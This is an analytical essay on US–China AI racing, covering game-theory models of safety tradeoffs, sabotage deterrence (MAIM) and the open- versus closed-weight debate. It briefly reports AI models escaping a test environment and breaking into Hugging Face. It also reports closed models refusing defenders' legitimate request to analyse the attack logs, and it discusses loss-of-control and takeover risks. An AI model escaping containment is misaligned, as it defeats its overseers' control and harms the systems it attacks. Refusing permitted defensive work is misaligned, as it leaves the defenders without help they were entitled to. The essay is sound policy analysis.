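There are small signs that American policy makes China more likely to race. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. Edelman asks whether American restrictions strengthened the nationalist camp in Beijing and helped it win support for a costly domestic chip industry, though he admits that we may never know.

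The order of events is evidence against the view that the United States invented the race. Transformer itself traces American fears to China's 2017 plan, and Xi's order to occupy the high ground came four years before Washington restricted advanced chips. Beijing has also relaxed some rules to move faster. Its July 2023 measures on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement that was in the draft, though they kept security assessments and political controls on content. Abiri sees this as a narrower version of the same sacrifice. American talk of a race may have hardened Chinese policy since then, but it did not create China's ambition to lead in AI.

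The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. The critics agree with him about the companies and do not deny that the governments are rivals, but they disagree that the governments are already racing. Even if the critics are right, either government could start a race by acting on the false belief that one is under way.

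## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

A small group of philosophers and AI researchers argue that speeding up, the usual response of governments that fear losing a race, can be a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own security. Such a country wants to be first because superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, might let its owner dominate everyone else. But AI that powerful could also escape its makers' control, or frighten a rival into attacking before it was finished, and these researchers think a race makes both dangers worse. Nobody knows how large the dangers are, but game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how large they must be before racing is against a country's interests.

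### Rival teams and skipped precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model gives each team a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score finishes first, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.9 scores −0.2 and loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.6, which scores −0.1.

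The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If n teams all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ from the cut. But the team would sometimes have won anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes disaster more likely, which reduces its expected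 payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), but if µ is at least en, the equilibrium is complete safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with µ, because when µ is high, skill decides the race and skipping precautions does little to improve a team's chance of winning.

How much safety teams choose depends on what they know about each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends only on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With e at 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level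 of only 0.25, while one ahead by 0.8 chooses complete safety.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for a few sample values:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

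These results come from a simple model and are not forecasts, but some of the patterns are general. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and not knowing teams' capabilities is always at least as safe as knowing them. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

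The result about information doesn't necessarily count against arms control inspections, because the teams in the model learn about each other's capability but never about each other's precautions. No team can therefore prove that it is being careful. An inspector who could confirm this would change the situation the model describes, but would probably also learn how close each side was to finishing.

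### A worked example with two countries

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two equally capable countries have the same payoffs. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is 0.8, and a disaster is worth 0. If both countries hold back, each wins half the time and the AI is safe. If only one races, it always wins, and the risk of disaster is d1. If both race, each wins half the time, and the risk of disaster is d2.

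| What happens | Payoff to the first country | d1 = 0.2, d2 = 0.3 | d1 = 0.5, d2 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 1 − d1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both hold back | 1 − e/2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both race | (1 − d2)(1 − e/2) | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| It holds back and the rival races | (1 − d1)(1 − e) | 0.16 | 0.10 |

With the lower risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.80 rather than 0.60) or races (0.42 rather than 0.16). Both therefore race and get 0.42, though both would have got 0.60 if they had held back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each country would do better by breaking its promise.

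With the higher risks, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each country now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (0.60 > 0.50), but still does better by racing if its rival races (0.24 > 0.10). Both will keep holding back as long as each expects the other to. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 58 percent likely to do the same.

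Which of the two games applies depends on whether 1 − e/2 is greater than 1 − d1, that is, whether d1 is greater than e/2. With e at 0.8, restraint is stable only if a lone racer faces more than a 40 percent chance of disaster. If mutual racing were dangerous enough, say with d1 at 0.5 and d2 at 0.9, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced, with a payoff of 0.10 instead of 0.06.

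*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This classification suggests that the same contest can be either game, depending on how dangerous the players think it is.

It also assumes that the countries are equals, so it may overstate the appeal of mutual restraint to a country that is ahead. Suppose the United States expected to win a mutual race 90 percent of the time, with a 30 percent risk of disaster. Racing would then be worth about 0.64 to it, more than the 0.60 from an agreement that gave each side an even chance. An agreement that preserved its lead would be worth 0.92. A leading country therefore has good reason to ask whether a pause would preserve its lead or let its rival catch up.

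### The racers' own assumptions

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for such a project are also reasons not to start it. They say the case for racing to superintelligence needs two assumptions. The first is that the first state to have it gains a decisive military advantage. That advantage would have to come from a sudden leap that defeats even nuclear deterrence, because rivals could match or stop a gradual improvement. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, and only examine what follows if both are true.

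One consequence is a risk of war, because China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the work was done. China would have no reason to attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing either. It also could not attack a project it did not know about, but one that needed so much electricity, so many chips and so many researchers would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Better security would keep Chinese spies from stealing the model and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

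Another danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. It would have to improve extremely fast to leave every rival behind, so methods of control that worked one month might fail the next. Even if the system could be controlled, the few people who ran it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier and could end the liberal democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

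They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the country it leaves behind gets 0. (The printed table lists the payoffs in an unusual order. These are the values that fit the text.)

The conclusion is a little hasty. They say both countries would prefer restraint if any of these disasters had a "non-negligible" probability, but 20 percent is not negligible, and in the worked example it still produced a prisoner's dilemma. Their case is stronger if the dangers accumulate, because a winner has to survive all of them. A country with an 80 percent chance of surviving each would have only about a 50 percent chance of surviving all three, and that is enough risk to turn the example into a stag hunt. This calculation counts the end of democracy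 as a disaster for the state, but a leader who expected to be in charge afterward might disagree.

Another example from Katzke and Futerman shows why trust is so important. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and so a 10 percent chance of disaster. If it does not build one, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that thought those two outcomes equally bad would build it, since 10 is less than 20. It would change its mind if it trusted an agreement to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could verify such an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems inconsistent with current practice, since laboratories use the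 same kinds of chips and data centers for commercial models and for research toward AGI.

Their argument also doesn't apply to much of American policy. As they note, a country can try to stay generally ahead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in October 2026 but are less sure about war. They accept that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to pull ahead, but policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and they fear that a race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

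A race could also lead to war by accident. Faster weapons leave less time for decisions, so a government may be tempted to let AI make those decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating even nuclear launches. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two countries could each overestimate their own strength and go to war because both expected to win.

### Deterrence by sabotage

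In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could prevent a race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished, whether they feared that it would succeed or that it would get out of control.

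The rivals would start with spying. They could then use insiders or hackers to tamper with the training data or quietly spoil the training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear program. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then fire missiles at the data center itself. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

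Hendrycks and colleagues say the great powers are already in this situation, because sabotage is fairly easy and defense is hard. Nobody can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees would still be a danger. To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments spell out how they would escalate, put data centers far from cities, let others see what the centers are doing and agree not to fortify them. They compare this last step to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable.

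They would let countries keep competing, and they favor making more chips at home and using AI in the armed forces. They oppose a bid for monopoly, such as a Manhattan Project in the desert that Chinese satellites could easily watch. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could check that the other was complying.

In the worked example, sabotage would make racing alone less attractive. If the rival would wreck a lone racer's project half the time, leaving the racer with 0.3, the average payoff from racing alone under the lower risks would fall from 0.80 to 0.55, below the 0.60 from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt even though the dangers of AI had not changed.

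Deterrence only works if the threat is believable and the attack succeeds. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a foreign program. Two of them, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had earlier objected in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if laboratories became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Securing laboratories against theft would therefore weaken deterrence. Governments may also struggle to tell when to strike, because progress toward superintelligence could look like a series of ordinary product releases. A government may wait too long if it wants proof, but could start a war over a harmless product if it acts on suspicion.

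### When a moratorium is in a country's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) gives more reason to hope for a voluntary pause. In its model, two countries choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing to make their AI fully safe. A safe win is worth 1, as before. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. The model also includes the capability gap between the countries and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. The greater the uncertainty, the less a lead or a burst of speed guarantees victory.

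A country does best to join a rival's pause if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1

Here s is the safety of a racing country, 0.85, and B is (1 − s)/σ, the boost from racing. P is the rival's chance of winning if both countries behave alike. To pause while the rival is racing, a country needs a higher value of C:

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × P − 1

For two equal countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

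| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 5.9 |

In the first row, the winner takes everything, so losing is worth 0. C is how far catastrophe falls below losing, as a multiple of how far winning is above it. Both countries race if C is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. In between, they are in a stag hunt. The choice therefore depends heavily on how bad someone thinks catastrophe is compared with losing, which the mathematics cannot settle. Someone who thinks human extinction is hundreds of times worse than Chinese dominance would pause whatever China did,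 while someone who thinks they are equally bad would set C at 0 and race.

A lead can also make the two countries behave differently. Suppose uncertainty is low and one country is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a racer gains by skipping precautions. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause and the laggard should race. The leader would still win about 62 percent of the time. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion because the laggard exploits the leader's caution.

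They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is proved safe and controllable, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Public worry matters only if leaders share it or fear the voters who do. Trump has played down the danger, which suggests that he expects little harm from loss of control (a low C).

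The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Both facts may be reasons for more caution about the claim that opinion is moving toward a moratorium, but they don't affect the algebra, which anyone can check.

### Spending a lead on safety

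Some supporters of racing take the danger of losing control of AI seriously and see it as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use some of it for safety work at the critical moment, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

The models partly support him. In the version of the Armstrong model where everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader takes more precautions as its advantage grows, and in the May 2026 model a leader may pause while its rival races. But in both models the leader's advantage comes from greater capability that it already has. A country that gets ahead by skipping precautions has given up the safety that its lead was meant to provide. Export controls are easier to defend on this reasoning than lighter testing, because they widen the gap without making American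 models less safe.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several things going right. China must not attack before the United States finishes. The United States must then persuade or force China to accept its rules without unacceptable losses, and American leaders must not use the technology to become dictators. The US government must also want to use its lead to work on safety when the time comes, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

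They prefer safety research that a country shares with its rivals. No government gains if another loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the worked example, sharing would lower both d1 and d2. That would make a race less deadly, but it could also tempt countries to race, because the danger of racing alone keeps restraint stable.

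### Countries are not single players

All of the two-country models treat the United States and China as if each were a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limitations. An American president faces a four-year election cycle and may choose what helps now over what would make the country safer in ten years. Companies have their own goals too, and an agreement between governments would do little if laboratories in each country went on racing one another.

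This objection only partly applies to the Armstrong model, because its players are teams, which could be companies. But its results suggest that a contest among several laboratories is usually more dangerous than one between two states. A government can regulate the companies on its own territory, but no one can regulate both governments, so an agreement between states may be necessary even if it isn't enough.

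Another problem is that most of these games have a single prize at the end, while real AI companies earn money along the way. Lisa Abraham and her colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, include these earnings in a model of the race to AGI. If the earnings are large, stopping is expensive even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Supporters of a moratorium can answer that it would cover only superintelligence, so companies could still sell their existing models and make ordinary improvements. That would lower the cost of stopping, but the limit would probably still matter to investors who are paying for the chance of something much bigger.

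### Whether safety costs speed

The Armstrong model subtracts safety from capability, so every precaution slows a team down. If precautions didn't slow teams down, every team would take them all, and a race would be no more dangerous than restraint. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader of the paper suggested that teams would need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world.

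Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give an economic version of this point in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. As AI lowers the cost of producing work, people's ability to check it becomes the scarce resource. Companies that can prove their systems are reliable, or take responsibility when they fail, should therefore have an advantage, so a laboratory might invest in testing out of commercial self-interest.

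But the same economists expect companies to deploy AI that nobody has properly checked, because they keep the profit while everyone else bears much of the risk. Competition rewards the safety that customers can see. Customers will notice if an AI agent deletes their files, but probably not if a laboratory skips a test for behavior that appears only in much more powerful systems. Rendall and colleagues go further and say that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. That is plausible for the tests and delays that matter most in a race to superintelligence, but less convincing for everyday reliability, which a useful product needs anyway.

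### How large the risk is

The estimates behind the models are mostly opinions. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent partly on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They note that median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5 percent. In their model, if the countries are equal, uncertainty is low and the winner takes all, using 5 percent instead of 15 raises the value of C needed for a mutual pause from 1.6 to 2.9.

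Hendrycks and colleagues are much more pessimistic about letting AI systems carry out AI research on their own at full speed. They think a country that did this would probably lose control of them. They fear that officials would accept even a double-digit risk to avoid falling behind, and contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's scientists could calculate that risk from known physics, but nobody can do the same for an AI that does not yet exist.

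James Fearon uses this uncertainty to question the whole argument. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but that did not make them improbable. Their reply is fair, though it does not make any particular estimate more reliable.

Katzke and Futerman do not put a number on the risk. They argue that it depends on how powerful the AI is, so people who doubt that AI could threaten humanity should also doubt that it could defeat a superpower. This challenges anyone who expects AI to provide a decisive advantage but dismisses the danger. It does not refute someone who expects superintelligence to be both decisive and controllable.

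The worked example shows how much confidence that person would need. At a 5 percent risk to a lone racer, restraint is stable only if e is below 0.1, meaning a rival's safe victory is worth at least 90 percent as much as one's own. That is a high value to place on a rival's victory, but disaster counts as zero on this scale. If disaster means that everyone dies, a government might well think that living in a world led by its rival was worth most of what winning would be.

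## Open weights or closed models: the case for each

Whether an AI company publishes its models' weights depends largely on how it expects to make money. A laboratory that wants users everywhere but lacks the chips to serve them has reason to publish, while one whose customers will pay extra for the best model has reason to keep it closed. The choice also matters to governments because it affects who can use, change or turn off a model.

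### Why a laboratory would give its model away

Open weights let customers run a model on their own servers without sending its maker any data. A bank in Jakarta can use Qwen this way without giving Alibaba any information about its clients. But the bank still has to trust how Alibaba trained the model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behavior by looking at its weights.

A closed laboratory needs enough chips to serve all its customers. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, but if they publish their weights, other companies can run the models for users. Possible hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). These hosts can buy Nvidia chips that Moonshot can't, so export controls do little to limit how many Americans use Moonshot's Kimi models.

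Outsiders can also improve a published model. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further to make its own coding model, Composer 2. Anysphere kept Composer 2 proprietary, so Moonshot didn't get the improvements, though it did gain a famous user. Some open-source software licenses require people who distribute a modified program to share their changes, but most open-weight licenses don't.

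The larger goal is market share. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that Chinese companies accept thin margins in the hope that their models will become the standard. The Chinese government supports this goal. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The report also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who hope to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making customers reluctant to leave.

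Some companies profit from open models without selling any. Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Open weights also protect customers from sudden government decisions, including American ones. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

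Washington ordered foreigners' access suspended, but Americans lost the models too, so reports that mention only foreigners understate the order's effect. Gordon describes the cutoff as brief, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says it lasted nearly three weeks. It began with a security vulnerability that the White House flagged and Anthropic considered less serious. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order took the best models away from defenders.

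Zhipu released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent. George Chen, a partner at the consulting firm Asia Group, asked how a country such as Singapore or India could plan around American models that might suddenly be banned.

Customers of a Chinese company's API face the same risk from the Chinese government, whose proposed export rules could keep the best Chinese models inside China. Neither government can take back weights that users have already downloaded, but either could block access to the next version.

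### Why a laboratory would keep its model closed

The cost of training is easier to recover if a model is closed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory spends $1 billion training a model that costs $5 to run for every million output tokens. If it keeps the model closed and charges $15, it earns $10 per million and recovers the training cost after selling 100 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, a hosting company that paid nothing for training can charge $6. The laboratory must match that price or lose customers, and at $6 it would have to sell ten times as many tokens to recover the training cost. The Manhattan Institute brief describes how competition among hosts pushes the price of an open model toward the cost of computing in this way.

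A closed laboratory can also fix faulty safeguards for every customer at once, or withdraw the model if the fault is bad enough. The power to withdraw a model also made the June shutdown possible, so customers may see a weakness in something safety engineers consider a strength.

Closed laboratories can also monitor how people use their models. This let Anthropic trace the fraudulent accounts that it says Chinese companies used to copy its models, though much of the copying had already happened by then. Closed laboratories can choose their customers too. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives approved organizations early access to models that are good at finding security flaws, without handing over the weights.

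Safety controls on closed models can block legitimate users. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyze the attack logs, but they refused on security grounds. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Closed laboratories could fix this by approving defenders in advance, but an organization that hasn't been approved may not have time to apply during a break-in.

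### Exceptions on both sides

A company's nationality only roughly predicts whether it will release open weights. Alibaba keeps its flagship model closed, while OpenAI has released gpt-oss with open weights. Meta gave away its Llama models for years, switched to a closed model with Muse Spark in 2026, and later released Muse Glimmer with open weights. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models, and the start-up Thinking Machines chose an open-weight model for its debut in July 2026.

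A company's position in the market explains these choices better than its country does. An open release makes sense for a company that needs users more than income from that model, such as a newcomer, a chipmaker or a laboratory that has fallen behind. A company with the best model has more to lose by publishing it. If this is right, Chinese laboratories should become less open as their models improve and their investors want profits. Alibaba's recent behavior fits this prediction, but one company is weak evidence.

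American companies release open models irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next one. The leading laboratories keep even their old models closed, partly because they fear distillation. They want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate against theft and other threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the exemption on the condition that they publish capable open models on a fixed schedule, after independent risk tests.

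### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has alarmed American companies more than any other open release. Moonshot introduced the model on July 16, 2026, eleven days before publishing its weights. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model anyone had released. At four bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Anyone can download K3, but very few people own a machine that can run it, so most users have to pay Moonshot or another host.

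Gordon notes that almost all Chinese companies use permissive licenses, which let people run and modify a model without paying. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 had an unusual condition that very large commercial products display its name. Some newer Chinese licenses go further and require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House committees. A company the size of Airbnb may therefore have to pay, though start-ups can still use the models for free.

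K3 was expensive for a Chinese model, at $15 per million output tokens, but Fable 5 cost $50. K3 ranked among the top three models in the world in Moonshot's own tests. It came first on Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. These votes measure which answers people prefer, so they don't prove K3 was better than Fable 5 at long or difficult work.

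The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 1.6 percent after the launch of K3. Shares in Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, fell 40 percent in two days, which suggests that investors saw K3 as a much bigger threat to Zhipu than to chipmakers.

On July 22, the director of the White House science office said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distill American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The suspected source model was Fable 5. TechRadar reports that Moonshot denied the accusation. If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence of what Moonshot could achieve alone, but customers can use the model either way.

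### What the usage figures measure

Most figures on the use of Chinese models come from OpenRouter, an American marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. These figures show a rapid rise. In 2025, open Chinese models reached 30 percent of usage in some weeks, according to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By July 2026, Chinese models accounted for more than half of the tokens American firms used on the platform.

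Uren (2026), in a column for Lawfare, gives a figure for August, and The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives a ranking for October. The measures differ, so the table doesn't show a single trend.

| Period | Measure on OpenRouter | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, some weeks | Open Chinese models' share of usage | Up to 30% | a16z |
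| Mid-July 2026 | Most-used models by tokens | Chinese models in all top five places | Axios |
| One week in July 2026 | Chinese models' share of tokens used by US firms | 57% | Gordon |
| August 2026 | Open-weight models' share of American token requests | 60%, most of it Chinese | Uren |
| October 2026 | Most-used models by tokens | Chinese models in the top three places | The Straits Times |

OpenRouter's data may greatly overstate Chinese models' share of American AI use. Its customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them, so they probably care more about price than other buyers do. A bank with a direct contract with OpenAI has little reason to go through a marketplace, and people who use ChatGPT in a browser don't appear in the data.

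OpenRouter's data also misses companies that run Qwen on their own servers, and the House committees warn that marketplace data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the error in the opposite direction. The figures are good evidence that price-conscious developers have moved to Chinese models, but they are not a reliable guide to the economy as a whole.

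### Usage without revenue

A large share of tokens can bring in a small share of revenue. If Chinese models handled 57 percent of tokens at a tenth of the American price, their developers would earn only about 12 percent of the revenue, and only if customers paid those developers. When another company hosts an open model, the developer may get nothing.

Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI developers, had revenue of $106 million in 2025, according to Gordon. OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of that year, The Information reported. Zhipu doesn't represent every Chinese developer, since Alibaba can also earn money from cloud services and DeepSeek is attached to a hedge fund, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are losing large amounts of money and are supported by state investment funds and subsidized computing.

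Investors have been willing to wait for returns. At times in 2026, Zhipu's market value exceeded $127 billion, about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in May, and Axios reported in July that business customers were still paying its premium prices.

The American laboratories may not need most of the market. One AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries and leave 5 percent to OpenAI or Anthropic. If those queries were hard enough that companies would pay 20 times as much for each one, they would bring in slightly more than half of the revenue. The danger for the laboratories is that cheaper models keep getting better at hard queries too.

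### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

In April 2026, the House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They published their findings on November 20 as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They questioned three companies, which described uses that would not appear in marketplace data.

Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American infrastructure for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered only "limited flexibility". DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved several families of Chinese models. Its technology chief says the company uses Kimi for "lower-level work" and gets better quality for less money. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

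Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It may also have a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought the company in August.

The committees rightly call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". All three companies had already talked publicly about using Chinese models, so they may be more enthusiastic than most. The cases show that large American companies find these models good enough for real work, but not how many other companies agree.

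The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to create a $5 billion program to replace it. A model may be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because a company can modify it, rename it and put it inside another product. But it should be easier to replace. The committees say replacing a model can take months, whereas removing telecom equipment took years. Companies that compare models regularly, as these three say they do, are also less likely to become dependent on one.

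The committees' least specific warning is that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren calls this "a bit handwavy" and says any AI system may have hidden flaws. He finds it reassuring that DoorDash treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the files. These precautions are sensible with American models too, but a company has more reason to worry about deliberate sabotage if a rival government has power over the developer.

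The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work. They also want the government to help open-weight developers build American alternatives by giving them computing power, lawful access to frontier models for training, and federal customers. Uren likes the second idea best, and says existing American open models aren't as good as the Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic may be less keen, because training on their models' outputs would amount to legal distillation.

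The Trump administration has discussed making companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. As of November 2026, it had not restricted private companies' use of those models.

### The July letter

Kimi K3 also set off an argument among American companies. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, OpenAI and SpaceX signed over the weekend. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including DoorDash but not Anthropic.

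The signatories argue that the United States will lead in AI by spreading it through factories, hospitals and small businesses, which don't need a frontier model for every task. Open weights make this cheaper and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but say closed models have dangers too. People can break into them or misuse them, and if a few companies own all the best models, a failure at one affects everybody. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

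Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that the letter also defends distillation. The signatories call it a widely used technique and want the law to target only unlawful copying. Google and OpenAI therefore signed a defense of a method that rivals can use against them. Signing had few other drawbacks for them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

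### Whose interests the warnings serve

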